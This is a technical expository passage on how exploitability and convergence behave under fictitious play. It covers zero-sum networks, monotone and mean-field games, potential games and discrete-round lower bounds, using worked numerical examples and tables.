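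In monotone games Q may be negative, and φ can fall faster than 1/t. Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors with 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, and has played only rock up to t = 1. People then play paper until t = 2.5, scissors until t = 4.25 and rock until t = 5.125. After that, each period between switches is half as long as the one before, so infinitely many switches occur before t = 6. At t = 6 the totals for the three actions are 2, 2 and 2, and the population is at equilibrium. The general bound at that time is φ(1)/t = 2/6, but φ is zero. Near the equilibrium the best response is still a single action, some distance from the population's average play, so Q stays well below zero however small φ becomes.

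### From zero exploitability to equilibrium

We know that φ tends to zero, and we want a statement about strategies. A limit point of a path is a profile that the path comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. The set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded, hence compact, so every path has at least one limit point. If x* is a limit point, there are times t_1, t_2, ... going to infinity such that x(t_k) tends to x*. Since φ is continuous, φ(x*) is the limit of φ(x(t_k)), which is zero, so x* is a Nash equilibrium.

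The distance from the path to the set of equilibria then tends to zero. For any ε > 0, let η be the smallest value of φ among profiles at least ε away from every equilibrium. This minimum exists by compactness and is positive because φ is zero only at equilibria. Once φ(0)e^(−s) is below η, the path is within ε of the set and stays there. The largest possible φ(0) is finite, so the same waiting time works for every starting profile. Hofbauer and Sorin call a set with this property a uniform global attractor, and they use it to extend the result to play in separate rounds.

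The argument does not assume that an equilibrium exists. Ewerhart and Valkanova point out that the argument proves existence for zero-sum networks, since φ must reach zero at some limit point.

### Points, distances and current play

Ewerhart and Valkanova caution that these results establish convergence only to the set of equilibria. If the equilibrium is unique, the path converges to it. Otherwise the path may keep moving among equilibria. For example, suppose the players in the triangle start at (0, 0, 0) and all show heads until t = 2, tails until t = 6, heads until t = 18, and so on, with each switch at three times the date of the one before. Their averages stay equal to one another, so everyone is always indifferent and every action is a best response. Exploitability stays at zero, yet the averages swing between 1/2 and −1/2 forever. Three players are unlikely to move in step like this,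 but the rule permits it. From any profile with φ > 0, the path in the triangle goes round the six-step cycle and tends to (0, 0, 0).

Proving convergence to a single point requires a separate argument. *Non‐algebraic Convergence Proofs for Continuous‐Time Fictitious Play* (2012) gives one for symmetric zero-sum games with four actions per player, where fictitious play converges to a particular equilibrium in a continuum of equilibria.

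The bound on φ doesn't give a rate for the distance to equilibrium either, because η depends on the game. If a lone player earns −y⁴ from a choice y, then φ = y⁴, which is only 0.0001 when y = 0.1. But in finite zero-sum games, φ is the largest of finitely many linear functions, so it grows at least in proportion to the distance from the equilibria. Hofbauer and Sorin credit Harris with the resulting 1/t rate for the distance in two-player games, and the same reasoning covers zero-sum networks. The factor of proportionality can still be tiny. If a player's better action is worth only 0.001 more than the other, their gain is at most 0.001, even if they always play the worse one.

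Under fictitious play, the convergence concerns the record and not the actions that players are using. In the triangle the coins shown at any moment after t = 1 are never all the same. Any such combination, taken as a profile in its own right, has φ = 4, the maximum in this game. So the exploitability of the record tends to zero while that of current play stays as high as it can be. Hadikhanloo and colleagues observe that the averaged process is at rest exactly at the equilibria, and that current play has no such simple description. In separate rounds, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, the players may need exponentially many rounds before they use any equilibrium action at all. (In the population story x is what people do now, so there the result does cover current behaviour.)

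The bound φ(1)/t applies to the players' total possible gain, so it limits each player's gain less tightly. A single player's gain can even rise over time. In the triangle, player 1 has nothing to gain at t = 1.5 but could gain 0.96 out of a total of 1.6 at t = 2.5. In a network of 1,000 players with φ(1) = 1,000, the average gain is at most 0.01 by t = 100, but the proof doesn't guarantee that every player's gain is at most 0.01 until t = 100,000.

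## Games with a continuum of players

In a network of 1,000 players, a bound on the total gain from changing strategy still allows one player to gain a great deal. If the players are interchangeable and all behave alike, this cannot happen, because everyone has the same expected gain. In the limit of infinitely many such players, no individual can influence the population as a whole. The proof that exploitability falls like 1/t still holds in this limit, even when players move around and plan ahead.

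Suppose each person in a crowd on a beach chooses between the side with a bar and the far side. If a share m of the crowd is on the bar side, the payoff is 1/2 − m there and −(1 − m) on the far side. At m = 1/2 these payoffs are 0 and −1/2. Someone who picks a side by coin toss, matching the crowd's split, gets −1/4 on average and could gain 1/4 by always choosing the bar side. The two payoffs are equal at m = 3/4, which is the equilibrium.

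Suppose fictitious play starts at t = 1 with a record of m = 1/2. Everyone goes to the bar side until the far side's share of the record, 1/(2t), has dropped to 1/4. That happens at t = 2, when exploitability reaches zero but the general bound φ(1)/t is still 1/8. Exploitability falls faster than the bound because each arrival makes the bar side less attractive, which makes Q negative (−1/2 at the start).

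### A population that moves

In mean-field games, players also move between states. The theory goes back to work by Lasry and Lions and by Huang and co-authors in the 2000s. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) studies a version with finitely many states, such as positions on a beach, and steps n = 0, ..., T. Following this literature, x now denotes a state rather than a strategy profile. At step n, a player in state x takes action a with probability π_n(a|x), moves to a new state x' with probability p(x'|x, a), and receives a reward r(x, a, μ_n), where μ_n(x) is the share of the population in state x at step n.

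The rules π_n together form a policy π. If everyone follows π, the population passes through a definite sequence of distributions, μ^π. Let J(π', μ) be the expected total reward of one player who uses π' while the population passes through μ. The exploitability of π is

φ(π) = max over π' of J(π', μ^π) − J(π, μ^π).

Both terms contain the same μ^π because one player's change of policy does not affect the population distribution. A policy with φ(π) = 0 is a mean-field equilibrium. Here φ is one player's expected gain, averaged over starting states, so it corresponds to the average of the players' gains in a finite game, not their sum.

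*Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) points out that computing the exploitability of a policy π requires finding only one best policy against the population that π produces. In this setting, one can find that policy by working backwards from the last step.

### The derivative with states

Total reward is not linear in the policy, because an early choice affects which states a player reaches later. It is linear in the share of the population that is in state x and takes action a at step n, ρ_n(x, a) = μ_n(x)π_n(a|x). Writing ρ' for the shares that would result from π',

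J(π', μ) = Σ_n Σ_{x,a} ρ'_n(x, a) r(x, a, μ_n).

Exploitability is therefore the maximum of r(μ)·(ρ' − ρ) over all ρ' that some policy can produce. This is the earlier formula F(x)·(y − x), with ρ as the strategy and the rewards as the payoff vector. In fictitious play, the population best-responds to its average distributions so far, and ρ moves straight towards the shares that this best response produces. The earlier calculation then gives dφ/dt = (−φ + Q)/t, which leaves only the sign of Q to determine.

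Perrin and colleagues settle it with two assumptions about the reward. The first is that it separates into two parts,

r(x, a, μ) = r̃(x, a) + r̄(x, μ),

so the crowd affects players through where they are and not through what they do there. The part r̃ does not change as the population changes, so it drops out of Q. The part r̄ is the same for every action, so we can add up over actions, and only the distributions over states remain. If z_n is the difference between the best response's distribution at step n and the current one,

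Q = Σ_n Σ_{x,y} z_n(x) · ∂r̄(x, μ_n)/∂μ_n(y) · z_n(y).

The second assumption is the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, which requires

Σ_x (μ(x) − μ'(x)) (r̄(x, μ) − r̄(x, μ')) ≤ 0

for any two distributions μ and μ'. Roughly, states become less rewarding as they fill up. The reward r̄ = −log μ(x), for example, satisfies the condition term by term, because the logarithm rises with μ(x). As in other monotone games, it follows that Q ≤ 0, so dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t and φ is at most φ(1)/t.

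*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) proves that, under the strict form of the condition, any two equilibria have the same distributions, although their policies may differ where players are indifferent.

### Why distributions are averaged

The proof also depends on what is averaged. Suppose that for half of the record everyone walked to the bar and stayed there, and for the other half everyone remained on the far side. The policy in the second half included a rule that anyone at the bar should leave, but it was never used because nobody was there. If we average the two policies, half of those who reach the bar leave it, although nobody in the record ever did.

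Perrin and colleagues average the distributions instead and derive the policy from the average. The probability of action a in state x is the share of all recorded visits to x in which people took a. In the example, everyone who reaches the bar stays.

This averaged policy reproduces the averaged distributions exactly. The distribution at one step is a linear function of ρ at the step before, so an average of possible paths of distributions is also a possible path. The argument requires that the movement probabilities p do not depend on the crowd. In a traffic jam they do depend on it, so the past distributions arose under different rules of movement. Guo and Laurière therefore treat the averaged distribution as the main output of fictitious play, and consider the policy recovered from it useful mainly once learning is close to equilibrium.

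### Shared shocks and discounting

Random events that affect all players at once, such as the bar closing, are called common noise. Policies and distributions then depend on the history of these events. The derivative of φ becomes a sum over histories, weighted by their probabilities, and monotonicity ensures that no history's interaction term increases φ. Perrin and colleagues obtain the same bound as without common noise, in what they describe as the first convergence result for a learning process in such games. However, the number of distributions to track grows with the number of possible histories.

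The bound also holds in games with no last step, where a reward n steps ahead is worth γⁿ times as much as one now, for some γ < 1. A single distribution replaces the sequence μ_n and weights the population's position at step n by γⁿ.

### Exact and learned best responses

Perrin and colleagues tested the method in separate rounds, for which they conjecture a slower rate than 1/t. They computed best responses both exactly, by backward induction using the known rules of the game, and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from simulated play. In that play, actions were random a fifth of the time.

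Their beach-bar game has 100 positions on a ring and a horizon of 15 steps. Players start spread out evenly and can stay or move one position left or right, and chance may push them one further. The reward is higher near the bar, includes a small penalty for moving, and has a term −log μ(x) that penalises crowded positions, where μ(x) is the share of players at position x. The crowd peaked around the bar both with exact best responses and with Q-learning. Exploitability fell at about 1/t with exact best responses and more slowly with Q-learning.

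In the second game, which has 100 positions and 30 steps, players lose reward for large moves and for being far from the population's average position. Two separate groups merged into one bell-shaped crowd, as theory predicts. Exploitability again fell at close to 1/t with exact best responses and more slowly with Q-learning.

The theorem doesn't explain this second result because the game breaks its assumptions. If two distributions have average positions m and m', the reward for staying near the average makes the Lasry–Lions sum a positive multiple of (m − m')², which violates monotonicity. The average position also affects how players move, and one reward term multiplies it by the player's action. The 1/t decline is therefore shown only for this game, but it suggests that monotonicity is not necessary for convergence.

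Q-learning probably progresses more slowly in part because its responses are only approximate, while the bound relies on exact ones. The gap between the methods persisted with common noise. In one test, the bar had a 1/2 probability of closing halfway through a 30-step game. Players began to move away from it before they knew whether it would close, and spread out evenly if it did.

### Several populations

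Populations with different interests can share the same space. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, define exploitability for such games as the sum over populations of a representative member's gain. Their condition, weak monotonicity, is

Σ_i Σ_{x,a} (ρ_i(x, a) − ρ'_i(x, a)) (r_i(x, a, μ) − r_i(x, a, μ')) ≤ 0,

where i runs over the populations and μ now contains all their distributions. The reward need not separate into two parts. Fictitious play again satisfies dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t, and this also proves that an equilibrium exists.

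Predator-prey games satisfy the condition. Suppose that population i gains as much from meeting members of population j in a state as population j loses. The effects between populations then cancel in Q, as they do in a zero-sum network, leaving only each population's aversion to its own crowding.

*Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) derives the same bound for risk-averse populations, but assumes monotonicity only for the part of the reward that depends on a player's own population. This assumption would not be enough with ordinary rewards. When two populations play Shapley's game against each other, a player's reward does not depend on their own population, so the assumption holds trivially, but fictitious play cycles. The bound must therefore rely on the special form of the risk-averse rewards.

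Perolat and colleagues mainly promote another rule, online mirror descent. Each population keeps a running total of how well each action would have done in each state and favours actions with high totals, so it never computes a best response. In continuous time, play converges to the equilibrium if the weak monotonicity condition holds strictly. The proof tracks a measure of distance from the equilibrium policy instead of φ and gives no convergence rate.

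In their experiments, mirror descent was consistently faster than fictitious play. One experiment simulated the evacuation of a building with 20 floors of 200 × 200 positions over 10,000 steps, which gives 8 billion states when each step is counted separately. Mirror descent used 0.21 terabytes of memory and fictitious play used 0.42, because fictitious play must store averages as well as current best responses.

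### From the continuum back to N players

Real populations are finite, so the limit is useful only if a policy with low exploitability there also leaves little to gain among N players. Suppose that all N use π and one of them considers switching to π'. That player's gain is at most

φ(π) + (error in the reward from π') + (error in the reward from π),

where each error is the difference between the expected reward in the N-player game and in the limit. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses this kind of split for policies learned from recorded data, with an error of order 1/√N. According to *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for any ε > 0 the gain is at most φ(π) + ε once N is large enough.

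The order 1/√N comes from random fluctuations in the shares of players at each location. If 100 people each choose the bar side with probability 3/4, the share who end up there has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 10,000 people, it is 0.43. In the two-sided beach game, these fluctuations average out because rewards are linear in the shares. That leaves only a player's own effect on the crowd, which is larger on the emptier side. At the mean-field equilibrium, each of N players could therefore gain exactly 1/(8N) by always choosing the bar side, or 1/160 for 20 players.

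The errors can accumulate over many steps. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that if the crowd does not affect how players move between states, a player in an N-player game can gain at most order T³/√N over T steps by deviating from a mean-field equilibrium. If the crowd does affect how players move, the bound may grow exponentially with T.

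They also show that such growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example has six states and two actions, and in equilibrium the population divides evenly between a left and a right side. A small accidental majority on one side draws in more players, and after about log N steps everyone is on the same side. Unless N is at least of order 2^T, which is about a billion for T = 30 steps, a player can gain an amount proportional to T by changing strategy.

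In stationary games, which go on forever with discounting, the loss can shrink as slowly as N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.9, having a million times as many players reduces the loss by a factor of only about 8, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 1/√N.

Guo and Laurière state their version of the N-player guarantee only for deviations to policies that depend on time and the player's own state, so a player who can observe the others might gain more. The guarantee also does not hold in reverse, because in some games the N-player equilibria do not approach those of the limit game. When players differ from one another, *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) compares the average gain from deviating in the two games, which may hide larger gains for some players.

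*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of 20, 100 and 1,000 players learned independently in games without states. The largest gain any player could get by changing strategy settled at a lower level in larger groups, though in most cases it took slightly longer to settle.

### Without monotonicity, and without averages

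When players want to be together, several equilibria can exist. Guo and Laurière give the example of animals that are safest in a group. If two locations are equally good, the whole group can settle at either, and the Lasry–Lions sum for these two outcomes is positive. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium in games without monotonicity is PPAD-complete, even if rewards are linear and the crowd has no effect on movement. An efficient method for all such games is therefore unlikely to exist.

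Guo and Laurière instead search for an equilibrium by minimising an objective, which does not require monotonicity. The objective is the sum of three non-negative terms, which measure how far the distributions depart from the rules of movement, how inconsistent the estimated values of states are with the rewards, and how much players use inferior actions. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and a policy with exploitability ε corresponds to a point where the objective is at most ε. But the objective is generally not convex, so a descent method can get stuck at a positive value, and convergence is guaranteed only locally.

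Researchers have also looked for a weaker form of monotonicity. Displacement monotonicity compares two populations by moving each player from one position to another, whereas the Lasry–Lions condition compares how many players are at each position. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) argues that exploitability falls at every step of fictitious play under the Lasry–Lions condition combined with suitable convexity. Whether displacement monotonicity alone is enough for convergence is an open question.

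The 1/t bound applies to the average of past play, but policies represented by neural networks are difficult to average. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the previous policy and repeatedly solves the penalised game, which makes the current policy converge.

The method in *MF-OML* (2024) works on the distributions ρ and also needs no averaging. In monotone games, it takes on the order of ε⁻² log(1/ε) iterations to bring exploitability below ε. If monotonicity holds with a margin proportional to the squared distance between distributions, it takes on the order of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is about seven million iterations in the first case and seven in the second.

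## Potential games, where exploitability is the speed of improvement

When players gain by choosing the same action, each player's move towards an action makes it more attractive to the others. Exploitability φ can then rise as the players learn, so the bound dφ/ds ≤ −φ fails. In a large class of such games, convergence follows instead from a second function, which never decreases and grows at rate φ.

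A game is an exact potential game if there is a function P of the strategy profile such that, whenever one player changes strategy alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as P. If all players always receive the same payoff, that payoff can serve as P. Payoffs can also differ between players, as in congestion games. Suppose seven drivers choose between two roads, and the trip takes k minutes on a road with k drivers. For each road, add up 1 + 2 + ... + k, and let P be minus the total for both roads. A driver who leaves a road with five drivers for one with two saves 5 − 3 = 2 minutes, and P rises by 2, from −18 to −16. Total travel time falls by 4 minutes, from 29 to 25, so the change in P equals the gain of the driver who moved, not the gain of the whole group.

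### The derivative of the potential

For mixed strategies, P(x) is the expected value of P. If player i alone moves with velocity z_i, player i's payoff changes at rate F_i(x)·z_i, and so does P. When everyone moves at once these rates add up. Under the best-response dynamic each rate is a gain from deviating, and so

dP/ds = δ_1 + ... + δ_N = φ.

Hadikhanloo and colleagues use the same identity for large populations, where fictitious play gives dP/dt = φ/t. In a weighted potential game, when player i alone changes strategy, their payoff changes by w_i times the change in P, for some fixed w_i > 0, so dP/ds is the sum of the δ_i/w_i.

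Since φ is the rate at which P increases, the second derivative of P is dφ/ds = −φ + Q. The interaction term Q is the curvature of P in the direction of travel, and it can have either sign.

Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of P. Integrating the identity gives

∫₀ˢ φ dr = P(x(s)) − P(x(0)) ≤ R.

The average and the smallest value of φ up to time s are therefore both at most R/s. This bound is much weaker than the one for monotone games, particularly under fictitious play, where s = ln t. There we can be sure that φ has been as low as ε at some moment only once t reaches e^(R/ε). With R = 1, that is about 22,000 for ε = 0.1 and about 10^43 for ε = 0.01.

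The integral bound also allows φ to rise again after a low value, but φ must still tend to zero. In a finite game, φ changes at a rate of at most some constant L. If φ reaches α > 0, it stays above α/2 for at least α/(2L) units of time, during which P rises by more than α²/(4L). P can rise by at most R in total, so φ cannot keep returning to α indefinitely. Since φ tends to zero, the path approaches the set of equilibria, as in monotone games.

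### A coordination game in which exploitability rises

In the version of matching pennies where both players want the coins to match, u_1 = u_2 = P = m_1·m_2, with m_i again the probability of heads minus that of tails. If both players start at the same small positive m, heads is the best response for both, so dm/ds = 1 − m. Exploitability is φ = 2m(1 − m), P is m², and Q is 2(1 − m)². Starting from m = 0.01:

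| s | m | φ | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Exploitability grows to 25 times its starting value before it falls to zero at m = 1. P rises throughout, and it rises fastest when φ peaks.

Q is negative elsewhere in the same game. Suppose the players start at m_1 = 0.2 and m_2 = −0.2. Player 1 moves towards tails and player 2 towards heads, and they meet at the mixed equilibrium (0, 0) after ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 units of time. Exploitability φ falls from 0.48 to zero. As in Sandholm's coordination example, the players may rest there for any length of time. If they then both move towards heads, φ rises again, from zero to 0.5. The current value of φ therefore doesn't bound its later values, and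 there is no fixed time after which φ is sure to stay small on every path.

### Almost every start, in almost every potential game

That difficulty comes from mixed equilibria. Harris conjectured in 1998 that continuous fictitious play nevertheless converges exponentially in s in every weighted potential game, with a constant that depends on the path. In *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Swenson and Kar (2017) proved a version of this for exact potential games. If the game is regular, the distance to the set of equilibria is at most c·e^(−s) from almost every starting profile, where c depends on the game and the start. Under fictitious play the bound becomes c/t. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) extended the result to weighted potential games in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*.

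The first step of the proof shows that almost no starting points lead to a mixed equilibrium. Near (0, 0) in the coordination game, the gap between P and its equilibrium value is on the order of the squared distance to (0, 0), while φ, the speed at which P climbs, is on the order of the distance. A path that converges to (0, 0) must therefore arrive in finite time. The same holds at every mixed equilibrium of a regular potential game. In finite time, the dynamic can shrink a region of profiles only by a finite factor, so it cannot shrink a region with positive volume to a point. The starting points that lead to a mixed equilibrium therefore have zero volume. In the coordination game, they form the line m_2 = −m_1, which has zero area in the square of possible profiles.

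Every other path ends at an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. In a regular game, that action is strictly better than the player's alternatives at the equilibrium and at all nearby profiles, so each player's best response stops changing once the path is close enough. The path then moves in a straight line to the equilibrium, and the remaining distance shrinks in exact proportion to e^(−s).

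A game is regular if all its equilibria are regular. In a potential game, a regular equilibrium must meet two conditions. The first is that every action a player leaves unused must be strictly worse than those in use. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone, but it fails this condition because B does just as well as A. If either player gives B any probability, B becomes strictly better for the other, and play moves away from this equilibrium.

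Such equilibria occur in standard models. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst single-action equilibria in congestion games are unstable saddle points of the potential. Researchers use these equilibria to prove that efficiency guarantees are tight, but learning paths reach them only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

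The second test is that the matrix of second derivatives of P with respect to the probabilities of the players who mix must be invertible. The coordination game passes at (0, 0). If three players all receive m_1·m_2·m_3, the profile (0, 0, 0) fails because every second derivative is zero there. That profile is also not an isolated equilibrium, since (0, 0, m_3) is an equilibrium for every m_3.

In *Regular Potential Games*, Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) prove that non-regular games form a closed set of measure zero among potential games of a given size, so a potential drawn at random gives a regular game with probability one. A regular game has a finite, odd number of equilibria, like the three in the coordination game. Harsanyi had already shown that almost all games are regular, but potential games have measure zero among all games, so his result did not rule out that they were exceptions.

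The weakness of the exponential bound for potential games is its constant c, which includes the time the path takes to get close to its final equilibrium. The theorem gives no limit on that time, and Swenson and colleagues note that c can become arbitrarily large as games get closer to irregular ones. In a zero-sum network, the constant is φ(1), which can be computed at the start.

### Fictitious play in rounds

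With separate rounds, a step of fictitious play has length 1/(n + 1), and P changes by

P(x_{n+1}) − P(x_n) = φ(x_n)/(n + 1) + an error of at most C/(n + 1)²,

for some constant C. The errors add up to a finite total, so the sum of φ(x_n)/(n + 1) over all rounds is finite too. The sum of 1/(n + 1) is infinite, which rules out φ staying above any positive number. Since φ also changes by at most a multiple of 1/(n + 1) per round, the earlier argument applies and φ tends to zero.

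Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria in every game where all N players have the same payoff. The theorem extends to potential games because best responses depend only on the potential P. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that the same result can also be proved using the best-response dynamic.

Sorin's example of players who alternate out of step can arise in this way. If the two players of the coordination game start with heads against tails, each copies the other's move in round 2, and both records are then exactly half heads. If they break every such tie by returning to their first moves, they alternate forever and lose a unit in every round. Yet φ tends to zero, and equals 2/n + 2/n² after an odd number n of rounds.

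Monderer and Shapley knew that fictitious play can converge to mixed equilibria, but conjectured that it rarely does so in two-player potential games. Swenson and colleagues proved this for continuous-time fictitious play in potential games with any number of players.

### The spiral

The number of rounds fictitious play needs to converge in potential games was an open question until *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) showed that some two-player games take more than exponentially many. The table shows such a game with four actions per player, where both players receive the listed payoff.

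| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive payoffs form a spiral that starts at the bottom left and ends at 7, the only equilibrium. From any other positive entry, only one player can gain by switching, and the switch leads to the next number. If the players start at 1, they must pass through every number in turn.

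Each visit lasts longer than the one before, because the record favours the old action. When the players reach the entry that pays 5, for example, the row player has been collecting payoffs from row 3 for some time, and row 2 has earned nothing against any past move. Row 2 now gains on row 3 by only one unit per round (6 against 5), and it has to make up the whole accumulated total. If T_k is the number of rounds that the players spend at payoff k, and ties go to the newer action, then

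T_k = (k − 1)(T_{k−1} + T_{k−2}),

with T_1 = 1 and T_0 = 0. The next table shows the record in the round before each switch. P is the expected payoff when both players draw their actions from the record.

| Round | Payoff in use | φ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 | 2.28 |
| 21 | 4 | 0.63 | 3.28 |
| 97 | 5 | 0.51 | 4.44 |
| 552 | 6 | 0.39 | 5.57 |

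The players first use the equilibrium in round 553. Exploitability then rises to 0.73 around round 927 and falls below 0.1 only around round 13,100. Panageas and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation with four actions, where φ rose after a switch and fell until the next one. In the long run φ is close to 1,357/t, compared with 1/t in continuous time for a zero-sum network that started at φ(1) = 1.

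Larger versions of the game add layers to the spiral. By the same recursion, the players first reach the equilibrium after about 2.6 million rounds with six actions each, and after about 59 billion with eight. For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove that getting close to equilibrium takes at least on the order of 4^n·((n/2 − 2)!)^4 rounds, whatever the rule for breaking ties. The bound assumes that play starts at the bottom left. A random start lands there with probability 1/n², so the expected number of rounds is still very large.

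Continuous fictitious play from the same start switches at exactly t = 2, 6, 21, 97 and 552, so the discrete rounds do not cause the slowness. In the time of the best-response dynamic, s = ln t, the last switch comes at s = 6.3, and at only s = 24.8 in the game with eight actions. A population that revises its current play at a constant rate would pass through the spiral fairly quickly, but players who weigh all past rounds equally need billions of rounds in the eight-action game.

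### More players, and a softer rule

With more players, the delays can be far longer even if each player has only two actions. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) treats the 2^n combinations of n players' actions as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, where neighbouring corners differ in one player's action. The construction uses a "snake", a path along the edges in which two corners are neighbours only if one directly follows the other. All players receive k at the kth corner of the path and 0 off it. At each corner before the last, only one player can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next corner.

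Fictitious play that starts at the tail follows the whole snake and spends at least (k − 1)! rounds at corner k. Snakes can visit a fixed fraction of all 2^n corners, so the number of rounds is at least of order 2^(c·2^n) for some c > 0. With seven players, the longest snake visits 51 of the 128 corners, and reaching its end takes more than 10^62 rounds. This result is for correlated fictitious play, whereas φ and P above use a separate record for each player. It also holds for approximate equilibria, but the tolerance has to shrink like 1/2^n if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

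Anagnostides and colleagues also adapt the two-player spiral to follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules in which players respond to past play but are penalised for concentrating on few actions. With m actions per player, these rules can need 2^(Ω(m log m)) rounds to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if the tolerance shrinks only polynomially in m. The Ω means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to m log m.

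They also prove an upper bound of exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds for any rule whose average regret tends to zero, provided players take turns and change strategy only if they gain at least ε in the current round. Every change raises P, so the number of changes is limited, but the wait before the next one can be a multiple of the number of rounds already played. The spiral is slow for the same reason, so the exponential bound is not just an artefact of the proof.

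Convergence can also take many rounds in zero-sum games, but the slowness has a different form. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs games in which φ falls only like t^(−1/k), for any whole number k ≥ 2.

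## Learning in separate rounds

In a zero-sum network, continuous fictitious play keeps t·φ constant, so the exploitability φ falls exactly as 1/t. In Brown's version, players move in rounds, and this product can grow. Let U_t = t·φ(x_t), where t now counts rounds. If U_t stays bounded, φ still falls like 1/t, but if U_t grows like √t, φ falls only like 1/√t.

### The cost of reacting late

Suppose the players choose actions a = (a_1, ..., a_N) in round t + 1 and actions c = (c_1, ..., c_N) in round t + 2. Let X(t) be the record after t rounds, which lists how often each player has used each action. Write u_i(a_i, X_-i(t)) for the total that action a_i would have earned against the others' record. The players' current payoffs cancel in a zero-sum network, so U is the sum of the best available totals:

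U_t = Σ u_i(a_i, X_-i(t)) and U_{t+1} = Σ u_i(c_i, X_-i(t+1)).

The later record is the earlier one plus the actions a. The new actions c therefore earn Σ u_i(c_i, X_-i(t)) against the old part of the record, which is at most U_t because a was the best response to it. The rest comes from the latest round, and so

U_{t+1} − U_t ≤ Σ u_i(c_i, a_-i).

The right-hand side is the sum of what each player's new action would earn against the others' old ones. If nobody switches, c equals a, and the sum is the players' total payoff, which is zero. So U can grow only when some player is about to switch, and by no more than a fixed amount that depends on the game. U never falls, because players can still choose their old actions, whose total payoff against the latest round is zero.

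This overshoot doesn't happen in continuous time, where a player switches the instant the new action catches up with the old one. In rounds, the new action may already be ahead by part of a round's payoff before anyone can respond. Exploitability after t rounds is the sum of U_1 and all the overshoots so far, divided by t, so it tends to zero only if overshoots become rare or small.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how they accumulate. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Both players start with rock and break ties between equally good actions in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always choose the same action. The table shows the record at the end of each run of one action, with the continuous-time value 2/t for comparison.

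| Rounds so far | Totals for rock, paper, scissors | U | φ | φ in continuous time | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | paper |
| 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | scissors |
| 9 | 2, −4, 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.22 | rock |
| 16 | 2, 3, −5 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.13 | paper |
| 25 | −7, 3, 4 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | scissors |
| 36 | 4, −8, 4 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.06 | rock |

After round 3, paper and scissors are tied at 1, and the tie rule keeps the players on paper for one more round. Scissors then leads with 2, and U has risen from 2 to 4. After round 9, rock ties with scissors, and the same rule makes the players switch to rock immediately, so U does not change.

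Every overshoot also lengthens the runs that follow, because the trailing action has a larger deficit to close. The runs last 1, 3, 5, 7, ... rounds, so n runs take n² rounds, while U grows by about 4/3 per run. Exploitability is therefore close to 1.33/√t. After 900 rounds it is 0.044, twenty times its value in continuous time.

If the players instead broke every tie in favor of the newer action, U would stay at 2 and φ would be exactly 2/t. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) also proves that a suitable fixed rule for ties keeps U bounded in rock-paper-scissors. But this requires the totals to be exactly equal at times, which may not happen when wins have unequal payoffs.

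### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's 1951 proof uses induction, removing one action from the game at a time. Shapiro worked through the induction in 1958 and showed that φ is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n actions. With ten actions each, the bound is of order t^(−1/18), so halving it takes 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Ewerhart and Valkanova note that the bound improves to order t^(−1/(n−1)) for symmetric games with n actions. For rock-paper-scissors this gives t^(−1/2), which matches the table.

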